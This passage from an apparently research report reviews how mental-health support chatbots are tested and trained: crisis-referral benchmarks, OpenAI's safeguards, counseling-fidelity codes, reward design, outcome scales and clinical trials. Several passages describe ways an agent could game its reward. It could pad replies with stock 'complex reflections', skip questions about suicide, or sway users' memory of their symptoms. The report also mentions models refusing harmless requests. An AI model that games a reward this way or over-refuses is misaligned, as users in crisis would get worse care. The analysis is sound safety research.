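A model that recognizes a crisis may still not refer the person to help. *DistressBench* (2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 conversations with user messages written by clinicians. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model met 71.4%, compared with 98.7% for clinicians' own replies. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step toward outside help, so a developer who tests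 only detection could miss much of this problem. Models also did worse in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in those with one (74.2%).

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) collected five models' replies to 2,046 messages from mental health datasets. The models were generally reliable with explicit disclosures of a crisis, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly and relied on formulaic replies. Among the smaller models, GPT-5 nano produced very few harmful replies and GPT-4o mini produced many more.

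Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a benchmark by the company Mpathic. The six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases in 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 clinicians. According to GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies but wasn't always proactive enough. Penalizing only harmful statements could produce the same weakness, because an agent can avoid them without ever asking about suicide.

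A model can also make the opposite mistake and pull back from the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd and Vaz (2025) recruited 43 practicing therapists and trainees to assess the open model OLMo-2-32b. As users gave more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. Judd and Vaz warn that this could leave people feeling dismissed and discourage them from seeking help again. They suggest other models may do the same, but they tested only one. A developer can check for this by scoring both whether the agent gives a referral and what it writes afterward.

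### OpenAI's safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expressed intent, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. A test that ends after the first referral would not detect this failure.

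Two months later, OpenAI reported on an updated version of GPT-5. Clinicians compared 630 responses from difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. An automated grader judged 91% of the new model's answers compliant with OpenAI's policies in more than 1,000 test conversations, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that its models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. The company chose hard cases for these tests, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

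In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of replies without disallowed content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for self-harm instructions. A reply can pass this test without asking the user anything or referring them to human help.

Risk can also emerge across several conversations. If on Monday a user described a plan to end her life, a request on Wednesday that looks harmless may need a more careful answer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

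OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, but it doesn't give the starting rates. If these are relative gains, 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could affect how the model treats someone in a later conversation.

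The trusted-contact feature comes closest to a handover. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can nominate another adult, who must accept the invitation. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to look at the case within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a brief alert with the general reason but no transcript.

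Human review should prevent some false alarms, and users choose who receives the alert. But the feature can't help users who haven't nominated a contact, and an hour is a long time in an emergency. The contact may also miss the message or not know what to do. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures on how many users enroll or how often an alert leads the contact to check in.

OpenAI tested its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on conversations involving self-harm and violence in which the danger emerges gradually and usually no single message reveals it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "significant gains" on all of these test sets. It also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary caveats. Both results are encouraging, because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse on the other. But testing whether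 replies are safe doesn't show how often the model asks about suicide, or whether a person at risk reaches human help.

### The missing test of rewards for relief

There appears to be no published test of crisis referral for any of the eight trained systems described earlier that reward relief or signs of it. Their designs make this omission easy to overlook. ESConv has no label for asking about safety or referring someone, so an audit of its eight strategies would count these actions as questions, information or suggestions. RLVER's simulated users have eight kinds of hidden need, but none is a need to reach human help. We therefore don't know whether rewarding relief makes an agent miss more crises, although the arithmetic gives a clear reason to expect that it does.

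The missing experiment would be fairly cheap, since Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one chatbot with VERA-MH costs about $220. A developer could have the same 100 simulated users each talk to the model twice before training and twice after, then compare how often it asks about suicide, refers at-risk users to human help, and wrongly treats the ten risk-free users as being in danger. The 180 conversations with at-risk users per version would give the developer roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of asking from 50% to 35%, if the conversations were independent. Scoring the same conversations with the distress-reduction reward would show whether the agent scored higher when it didn't ask about suicide.

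## Scoring the agent's counseling skills instead of the user's mood

A developer could reward the agent for doing what a trained counselor would do, instead of asking how the seeker feels. Researchers already measure this in human counselors. A coder listens to a recorded session and uses a manual to score how well the counselor's utterances follow a particular method. This score is called a counseling-fidelity code. With such a score, if a seeker writes that she no longer sees the point, the agent can get credit for a good question immediately, even if the question doesn't make her feel better.

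The main manuals cover two methods. Motivational interviewing, which the Dutch chat counselors learned, is an approach to mixed feelings about change. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) helps people test the thoughts and change the habits that keep a problem going.

### What coders listen for

*Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, 2000) has coders go through each tape at least three times. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is a shorter version that takes one pass through a 20-minute segment. But the MITI doesn't measure change talk (what clients say in favor of changing), according to *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from CASAA, the University of New Mexico center that maintains both codes.

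Coders using the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) give the counselor four overall scores from 1 to 5. Two cover how the counselor handles the client's arguments for and against change, and the others cover partnership and empathy. Coders also count ten kinds of behavior, such as questions, affirmations and confrontations. They code each utterance, meaning one complete thought, but use each code only once per uninterrupted stretch of counselor speech, which is roughly one message in a chat.

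A reflection gives back something the client has just said. A simple reflection adds little, and a complex one adds substantial meaning. If a client is raging about a relative's third speeding ticket, "You're furious about this" is simple and "This is the last straw for you" is complex. The manual suggests these thresholds for competence:

| Summary score | How to calculate it | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
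| Relational | Average of partnership and empathy | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical | Average of the two scores for handling talk about change | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | Complex reflections divided by all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | All reflections divided by all questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |

Moyers and colleagues based the thresholds on expert opinion and had no data to validate them. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a later review of motivational interviewing for vets, includes the same caveat.

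For CBT, coders use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6. The items cover general skills such as understanding, structure such as setting an agenda and assigning homework, and techniques such as guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that help patients reach their own conclusions. Clinical trials conventionally require a total of at least 40 out of 66, according to *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*.

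Neither manual was written for a casual support chat. Moyers and colleagues warn that the MITI is of limited value when there is no specific behavior to change, because a counselor who rightly avoids steering the client can get low scores. A grieving person has no such behavior to change, and a user who wants to talk for ten minutes may not need an agenda or homework.

### Coding a short conversation

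Suppose the seeker whose hours were cut has been drinking wine to get to sleep and wants to cut down. In this invented conversation, the coder would probably assign these codes:

| What she has just told the supporter | Supporter's reply | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks wine every night to get to sleep | "You're using wine to get to sleep. How much do you have?" | Simple reflection, question |
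| Most of a bottle, and she still wakes at three | "It knocks you out but doesn't give you the rest you need." | Complex reflection |
| Without it, she lies there thinking about the rent | "So it also keeps the rent out of your head. What would you rather do with those hours?" | Complex reflection, question |
| She went without it on two evenings last week | "Two evenings, in a week like that, took real effort. How did you manage it?" | Affirmation, question |
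| She phoned her sister both times | "Company did what you were hoping the wine would do." | Complex reflection |

There are four reflections and three questions, so the reflection-to-question ratio is about 1.33, between the thresholds for fair and good. Three of the four reflections (75%) are complex, well above the threshold for good.

Now suppose the supporter sends four more messages that only repeat her words, such as "You're tired" and "The rent is due on Friday". The ratio rises to 8/3, or about 2.67, which counts as good, although these messages haven't helped her drink less or sleep better. The share of complex reflections falls to 37.5%, just below fair, so the second measure penalizes the repetition. But a policy could learn to add a stock guess about her feelings to each of the four messages, such as "and it feels as if it will never end". If the coder counted those as complex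 reflections, the share would be 87.5%.

The ratio also penalizes questions. Also asking her whether she has thought about suicide would lower it from 4:3 to 4:4, because the MITI has no separate code for questions about safety. Dropping two of the original questions would raise the ratio to 4:1. A human coder can correct for this with a low empathy score, but a reward based only on the counts can't.

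### How well human coders agree

In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes*, CBT trainers rated the same 15 sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.61. They agreed in 93% of cases on whether a session reached the pass mark of 40 points, but such agreement is easy to achieve if most sessions score well above or below the mark.

Agreement between raters on the MITI depends on what they are judging. *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* had two raters use an earlier version. Their intraclass correlation was 0.83 for simple reflections, 0.63 for complex ones and 0.53 for empathy, but only 0.37 for collaboration and 0.37 for behavior that goes against the method. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* left the overall ratings out of its analysis because its raters agreed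 too little. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence and Competence Scale* also found low agreement among CBT raters on items about the therapeutic relationship. The qualities that matter most in emotional support are therefore among the hardest to score consistently.

Training helps coders agree. *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* reports good to excellent agreement on all but two MITI measures among Swedish coders who had 120 hours of training and met weekly to code together. A developer who hires a few counselors for an afternoon is unlikely to get the same level of agreement.

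### From PARTNER to fidelity-based training

Researchers were rewarding models for a supporter's skills before today's chatbots existed. In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train PARTNER, a GPT-2-based system that rewrites replies from volunteers on the peer-support site TalkLife. A classifier with about 80% accuracy scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy: reacting warmly, showing understanding of the seeker's experience, and exploring it further. Other rewards, for fluency, variety and relevance to the seeker's post, discouraged PARTNER from adding "I understand how you feel" to every reply.

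PARTNER increased empathy over 35% more than comparison methods, and experts in clinical psychology preferred its rewrites. The experts' preference is better evidence, because the automatic test of empathy used the same measure as the reward. That measure rewards exploration, but a reply can score higher without any. In Sharma and colleagues' example of the task, the improved reply tells someone with bipolar disorder that being manic is scary and that the writer is sorry, but it keeps the original "Try to relax" and adds no questions.

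Several recent systems train on counseling criteria without a fidelity manual. *MACBT* (2026), a CBT system, samples four replies to each message and scores them for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. It then trains on 1,347 pairs of best and worst replies. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) builds preference pairs from a set of counseling principles. Two hired psychotherapists labeled 200 of the pairs as a check. Its reward models gave more accurate probabilities than a much larger general-purpose one, but the test pairs came from the same dataset.

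Other systems focus more directly on counseling methods. *MIThinker* (2026) trains a model to reason about the client before a counselor model replies. Its reward is the sum of scores for correct format, for matching a reference answer's motivational-interviewing strategies and reading of the client, and for reasoning that a separate reward model rates as sensible. Like imitation, the reward for matching undervalues good strategies that differ from the reference. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains a therapy chatbot with GRPO and evaluates it on the skills in the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Two CBT practitioners, both coauthors of the paper, rated the conversations without knowing which came from the trained model. Ratings from clinicians outside the project would be a useful addition.

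A language model can fill in the scale much more cheaply, but its scores may not separate good sessions from ordinary ones. In *Psy-Chronicle* (2026), GPT-4o rated 100 synthetic counseling sessions and gave an average of 5.60 out of 6 on six general items. If a GRPO reward used those six items, most replies would score about the same, and training would act on the small differences that remained. The averages were lower for agenda (4.00), homework (4.00) and asking for feedback (3.50). *DMT-CBT* (2026) leaves out all three when it uses a language model to score its counseling sessions.

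### Penalizing one mistake can encourage another

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on fidelity-based training. It examines moments when a client argues against changing. A counselor can fail by capitulating (dropping the goal to keep the client comfortable) or by confronting the client with arguments and lectures. A judge model scored replies from 0 to 3 on goal persistence and on attunement to the client, two scales based on the MITI.

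They trained three small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For a conversation $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. Chen and colleagues changed only which kind of failure appeared as the rejected reply. A third model family then compared each trained model's replies with the original's, without knowing which was which. For Qwen3-8B, the new version won this share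 of comparisons:

| Version | Better goal persistence | Better attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |
| Trained against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| Trained against both | 42% | 58% |
| Trained against confrontation | 40% | 61% |

Training against confrontation made the model more attuned but less persistent. When a client said that five or six beers were spread over a whole evening, the original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model replied, "That's a good point." Persistence fell in all nine training runs across the three models, while attunement rose in only two of the three. With $\beta$ lowered from 0.5 to 0.05, the trained model won 26% of comparisons on persistence and 73% on attunement.

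Training against capitulation had little effect because the models rarely capitulated. Before training, they confronted clients in 24% to 60% of replies and capitulated in 3% to 8.5%. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found heavy use of reassurance in ESConv. The results may differ because the clients here were resisting a change that the models considered healthy. Developers should therefore measure how often a model makes each mistake before choosing which to penalize.

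Chen and colleagues attribute the lost persistence to the optimization because a simple instruction improved attunement more. But persistence with the instruction was 45%, with a confidence interval of 37% to 53%, which overlaps the 35% to 45% for training against confrontation. The instruction was clearly better for attunement, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also preserved persistence.

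These skills are hard to score. In the study's human check, three coders with counseling training barely agreed with one another on goal persistence (weighted kappa of 0.13) and agreed moderately on attunement (0.42). When they compared pairs of replies, the majority's choice matched the judge model's 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement. The experiment tested single replies and didn't measure whether any client drank less.

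### Does following the manual help clients?

On average, therapists' fidelity scores barely predict how well their clients do. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome*, pooled studies of adherence (whether therapists use the prescribed techniques) and competence (how skillfully they use them). The correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was statistically significant.

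*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) covered 62 studies and also found no significant link between adherence and outcome. Competence correlated with outcome at 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between clients, but only in studies that didn't adjust for some therapists getting better results in general. Measures that combined adherence and competence correlated with outcome at 0.15 without that adjustment and 0.23 with it, though the second figure is very uncertain. The paper also cites an analysis of seven CBT studies in which competence correlated at 0.38 with improvement in depression. Competence is therefore probably linked to outcome for some treatments, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good result.

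The evidence on motivational interviewing is just as mixed. Magill and colleagues pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants (*Proceedings of the 14th annual conference of INEBRIA*, 2017). According to a summary in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, counselors who followed the method heard more change talk from clients, but also more arguments against changing. The pooled studies did not support the theory that the counselor's empathy and general spirit drive change. *Intervention Fidelity of Telephone Motivational Interviewing* followed 232 people for 47 weeks. A higher share of responses consistent with the method was associated with exercising more and eating more fruit, but a better score for overall spirit was associated with less progress in eating vegetables.

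One reason is that a count doesn't show what the counselor chose to reflect. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyzed 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia. Reflections about taking medication usually led to change talk, while reflections about not taking it mostly led to arguments against taking it. The MITI counts both as reflections and captures the difference only in its overall scores.

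A weak correlation limits how much training can improve replies. In the earlier example, where a developer keeps the best-scoring of eight replies, a correlation of 0.17 would make the chosen reply about 0.24 standard deviations better than average, and 0.07 would make it 0.10 better. The figure was 0.49 for the model that predicted ESConv seekers' distress, but that was their distress just after a chat. Power and colleagues included only outcomes measured after therapy had ended. A small lasting benefit may be worth more than a larger one that fades by the next day.

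These correlations may also mislead in either direction. Trials select and train their therapists, so the scores vary little, which can hide a real effect. But a cooperative client makes the manual easier to follow and may have improved anyway, which can inflate the correlation. The therapists also weren't optimizing their scores, so the correlations don't show what happens when a policy pushes a score far beyond the range seen in people.

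A fidelity score may work better for catching bad counseling than for ranking good counseling. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship between therapists' CBT competence and client outcomes, although clients of the most competent tenth of therapists did best and those of the least competent tenth did worst. If the same pattern holds for agents, a developer gains more by penalizing clearly poor replies than by trying to perfect adequate ones.

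### What a fidelity reward can credit

Although fidelity codes are only weakly linked to outcomes, they correct some faults of a reward for relief. A conversation can score well even if the seeker ends it in tears, so the agent isn't penalized for asking about something painful. Under the MITI, coders give no credit for generic praise such as "You did great!" or "I am really proud of you", and they usually stop counting affirmations after the first two or three. Most of the praise that MICA's policy gave the user who had learned to park would have received no credit. Under the manual, coders must also distinguish empathy from sympathy and warmth.

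The rules still allow premature reassurance. When a client says she is a terrible mother, the manual counts the reply "you are still a great mother" as an affirmation, although the counselor may not know whether it is true.

The choice of manual also affects whether the agent learns to challenge a seeker. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale credits questions that help patients examine their own thoughts, such as "everyone would be better off without me." The MITI counts direct disagreement as confrontation but gives credit for asking permission to share a concern. An agent trained on the MITI could therefore learn to raise doubts politely, or to avoid raising them at all, as Chen and colleagues' models partly did.

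Mistakes in a fidelity score are easier to find than mistakes in a mood score, because each code is tied to particular words. In Chen and colleagues' first comparison, two judge models agreed poorly on whether a reply kept the client's goal in the conversation (kappa of 0.33). After the judges were required to quote the words that did so, and to give a low score if they couldn't find any, kappa rose to 0.60.

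## Choosing outcome measures that clinicians would accept

A fidelity code rates only the agent's side of the conversation. Clinicians deciding whether to recommend the agent would also want to know whether its users became less depressed, whether they coped better at work and at home, and whether any came to harm. Clinical researchers usually measure these outcomes with standard instruments, whose errors they have already studied in people.

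### Six instruments compared

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the reliability figures for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 in the table below, and it also cites the thresholds for meaningful change on both. The other figures are conventional in the clinical literature. Reliability here means internal consistency, or how closely a person's answers to the different items agree, with a maximum of 1.

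| Instrument | What it measures | Period covered | Range | Reliability | Smallest meaningful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression | Two weeks | 0–27 | 0.87 | About 3.3 points |
| GAD-7 | Symptoms of anxiety | Two weeks | 0–21 | 0.89 | About 3.7 points |
| Outcome Rating Scale | Personal, family, social and overall well-being | One week | 0–40 | About 0.9 | 5 points |
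| Working Alliance Inventory (12 items) | Bond with the therapist, agreement on goals and tasks | None fixed | 1–5 | About 0.9 | None agreed |
| Work and Social Adjustment Scale | Difficulty with work, home, leisure and relationships | None fixed | 0–40 | 0.7–0.9 | About 8 points |
| Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale | Suicidal thoughts and behavior | Lifetime, past month or since last asked | Thoughts 0–5, behavior recorded separately | No single figure | No point value; new intent or behavior always matters |

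A developer needs more than one of these measures. A seeker's PHQ-9 score can fall because she sleeps and eats better while she still avoids her friends, which the Work and Social Adjustment Scale should pick up. The PHQ-9 total can also hide danger, because only one of its nine items covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and that item adds at most 3 points. If it rises from 0 to 2 while the other items fall by 8 points in total, the overall score still drops by 6. The developer should therefore always look at this item separately and follow it up with a proper risk assessment.

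The alliance score describes the user's relationship with the agent and isn't an outcome. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1,205 users with signs of anxiety or depression gave the chatbot Wysa an average alliance score of 3.64 out of 5 within five days of installing it. The bond items averaged 3.98. A good bond may help people do the work of therapy, but these users formed theirs before anyone could know whether they would get better.

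### Why the PHQ-9 can't score one chat

People filling in the PHQ-9 report how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Suppose the seeker whose hours were cut fills it in just before and just after a half-hour conversation with the agent. The two periods she describes overlap by more than 99.8%. If she has slept badly nearly every night for two weeks, that is still true after the conversation, even if the agent was kind.

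An honest and careful seeker would therefore give almost the same answers, and the agent would get no reward. If her score does fall sharply, her better mood has most likely changed how she remembers the fortnight. Rewarding that drop would teach the agent to influence her memory of her symptoms.

Waiting a week doesn't fully solve the problem, because half of the period she reports on still came before the chat. The first score that covers only the time afterward comes two weeks after the chat, and by then ten more chats and a new job may also have affected it. A developer could change the wording to "right now", but the published thresholds would no longer apply. The PHQ-9 is better suited to judging a few weeks of support as a whole.

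### When a change is larger than measurement error

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical significance*, gave the usual test for whether one person's score has changed by more than measurement error would be likely to produce. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are her two scores, $SD$ is the standard deviation of people's scores at the start and $r$ is the scale's reliability, the change is reliable when

$$|x_2-x_1| > 1.96 \times SD\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

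The term $SD\sqrt{1-r}$ is the typical error in one score. The 2 accounts for error in both scores. Only about 5% of people whose true state hadn't changed would exceed the limit by chance.

For a distress rating from 1 to 5, assume a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, since a single item is less reliable than a long questionnaire. The limit is then

$$1.96 \times 1 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.4} \approx 1.75$$

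A seeker who can choose only whole numbers therefore has to improve by 2 points. ESConv's filter counted a fall of 1 point as a sign of success, but under these assumptions about 13% of seekers whose distress hadn't changed would appear to improve by at least that much. The rule applies to individuals. Random errors mostly cancel out when scores are averaged over a thousand seekers, so a developer can detect a much smaller average difference between two policies.

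For the PHQ-9, the effect sizes that Kuta and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 5.7. With a reliability of 0.87, the limit is also about 5.7 points, so a person's score has to fall by 6 to be distinguishable from error. England's NHS Talking Therapies service uses the same threshold. That is well above the 3.3 points in the table, so an improvement can matter to someone and still be too small to distinguish from error in that person's score.

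Jacobson and Truax also required the person to end up scoring in the range of people without the disorder. A PHQ-9 score that falls from 24 to 17 is a reliable improvement, but someone who scores 17 is still seriously depressed. Clinicians would want to know how many people improved reliably, how many recovered in this stricter sense, and how many got reliably worse. As with distress ratings, only a comparison group can show whether the agent caused the change.

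### Three trials of support agents

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. Kuta and colleagues tested ChatMind, a chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy, a short treatment in which people look for small practical steps. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested Kai, an agent that students reached through a messaging app.

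| | Therabot | ChatMind | Kai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | 995 distressed students in Israel |
| Comparison | Waiting list | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | Group therapy, or waiting list |
| Length | 4 weeks, then 4 more with access but no prompts | 3 weeks | 12 weeks, with a follow-up 3 months later |
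| PHQ-9 advantage over no treatment | 3.5 points at 4 weeks, 3.7 at 8 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| PHQ-9 advantage over the active comparison | Not tested | 0.2 points (not significant) | 0.7 points |
| Response to a crisis | Staff monitored messages | Automatic referral to helplines | Automatic detection, with staff on call |

### What a waiting list can show

Therabot has the largest reported effects. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating disorder concerns. Standardized effects compared with the waiting list were about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating concerns, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

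Therabot's effect is smaller than the percentages suggest. After eight weeks, depressed users' PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 7.93 points, but those of depressed people on the waiting list had also fallen, by 4.22. More than half of the improvement therefore happened without Therabot, probably through regression to the mean and the ordinary course of depression. The remaining 3.71 points are still slightly more than the smallest meaningful change.

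That remainder includes everything that differed between using Therabot and waiting, such as daily prompts, the sense of getting treatment, and having something to do about the problem. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help because they expect treatment soon. The trial is good evidence that Therabot with its support staff was better than waiting, but it does not show whether another chatbot, or a workbook with daily reminders, would have done as well. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active comparison.

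The treatment included staff, who stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, later told an advisory committee that his team had monitored all messages in near real time. A developer who released the same model without the staff would be offering a treatment the trial didn't test.

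Benefits look smaller in people who are mostly well. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a multi-institution trial, found slight gains in positive mood, calm and well-being (standardized effects of 0.04) and no significant change in depression, anxiety or stress. Participants used the app only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, and people with few symptoms have little room to improve. But these factors can't explain every disappointing result. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports a null result in a group where about one woman in eight has symptoms of depression.

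Some studies have no comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who chose to use a chatbot built for mental health. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026) reports small-to-moderate falls in depression and anxiety among people paid to take part. Such studies can test whether people will use an agent and whether its safety procedures work. In the 2026 study, 8% of participants set off an automatic alert, and staff reviewed every case within two hours. But the falls in symptoms could have happened without the chatbot, as they did for people on Therabot's waiting list.

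### What active comparisons add

In the ChatMind trial, both chatbots lowered PHQ-9 scores compared with questionnaires alone, by 2.67 points for ChatMind and 2.47 for ChatGPT. The similar results give no sign that ChatMind's specialized design helped. If Kuta and colleagues had left ChatGPT out, readers might have credited solution-focused therapy with the whole improvement. The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots were equally effective, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's.

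Neither improvement reached 3.3 points, and changes in anxiety, well-being and impairment from depression weren't significant. ChatMind's effect on depression was borderline. Its p-value was 0.046 after correction for multiple tests, but Kuta and colleagues tested only for an improvement, and an ordinary two-sided test would have doubled that value.

Many people also dropped out. The paper's text reports that 92 of the 147 participants (63%) completed the follow-up survey, at similar rates in each group, but its participant table implies that only 71 (48%) did, with the most dropout in the ChatMind group. The table fits better with the analysis, which mentions substantially higher dropout from ChatMind.

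Kai was compared with group therapy, which should have been a more demanding test. Students in group therapy met a psychologist for 90 minutes a week, in groups of about 20. After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7 than the therapy groups and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list. These two differences are almost the same, so group therapy evidently reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Outperforming it is much less impressive than outperforming a treatment that worked.

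Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* reports that anxiety among Kai's users fell only from 7.27 to 6.28 and was 6.16 three months later. More than half of Kai's advantage came from anxiety rising in the other two groups. The trial took place during a war, so protecting people from a rise in anxiety would be a benefit, but it isn't the same as relieving anxiety they already had. Kai's advantage on depression was no longer significant after adjustment for other variables, and post-traumatic stress didn't differ among the groups.

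NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-терапевт в кармане* reports that 58% of Kai's users with clinical levels of anxiety moved into the healthy range, and that 61% of users continued throughout. The 58% figure would be more informative if compared with the share who recovered in the other groups. Students who rated their alliance with Kai more highly also improved more, but feeling better may have led them to give the higher ratings.

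Uneven dropout can make an active comparison unreliable. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, a trial in Hong Kong, assigned 124 people equally to the two services. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, but only 41 in the hotline group did. Chatbot users' average PHQ-9 score fell from 5.13 to 3.68, a statistically significant drop but well short of 3.3 points. Data from the missing third of the hotline group could easily have changed how the two services compared.

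Pooling trials hasn't settled the size of the benefit:

| Analysis | Trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | −0.40 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 | −0.46 | Not given |
| An analysis described in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 18 | −0.26 | −0.19 |

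The averages combine very different trials. In the 18-trial analysis in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, five trials used a waiting list and four compared the chatbot with books. Most trials lasted eight weeks or less, and only two had a follow-up at three months. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) estimates that the true effect in a new setting could lie between −1.50 (a very large benefit) and 0.58 (a moderate harm). Kuta and colleagues add that most earlier trials tested chatbots that follow rules or retrieve prepared replies, so the pooled figures may not apply to generative agents.

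### Functioning, harm and other care

Fewer symptoms don't guarantee a better daily life. In the ChatMind trial, scores on the scale that covers impairment from depression improved by only 1.13 points more with the chatbot than with questionnaires alone, and the difference wasn't significant. Kuta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may affect symptoms more than daily functioning. Three weeks is also a short time to repair a friendship or return to work.

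*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), a survey of people who use Ash, covers more of what clinicians care about. Users reported how much their mental health had affected their daily activities over six months, and whether they felt better than six months earlier. But it surveyed users only once, so it relies on their memories of how they used to feel. People who had given up on Ash were also presumably less likely to take part.

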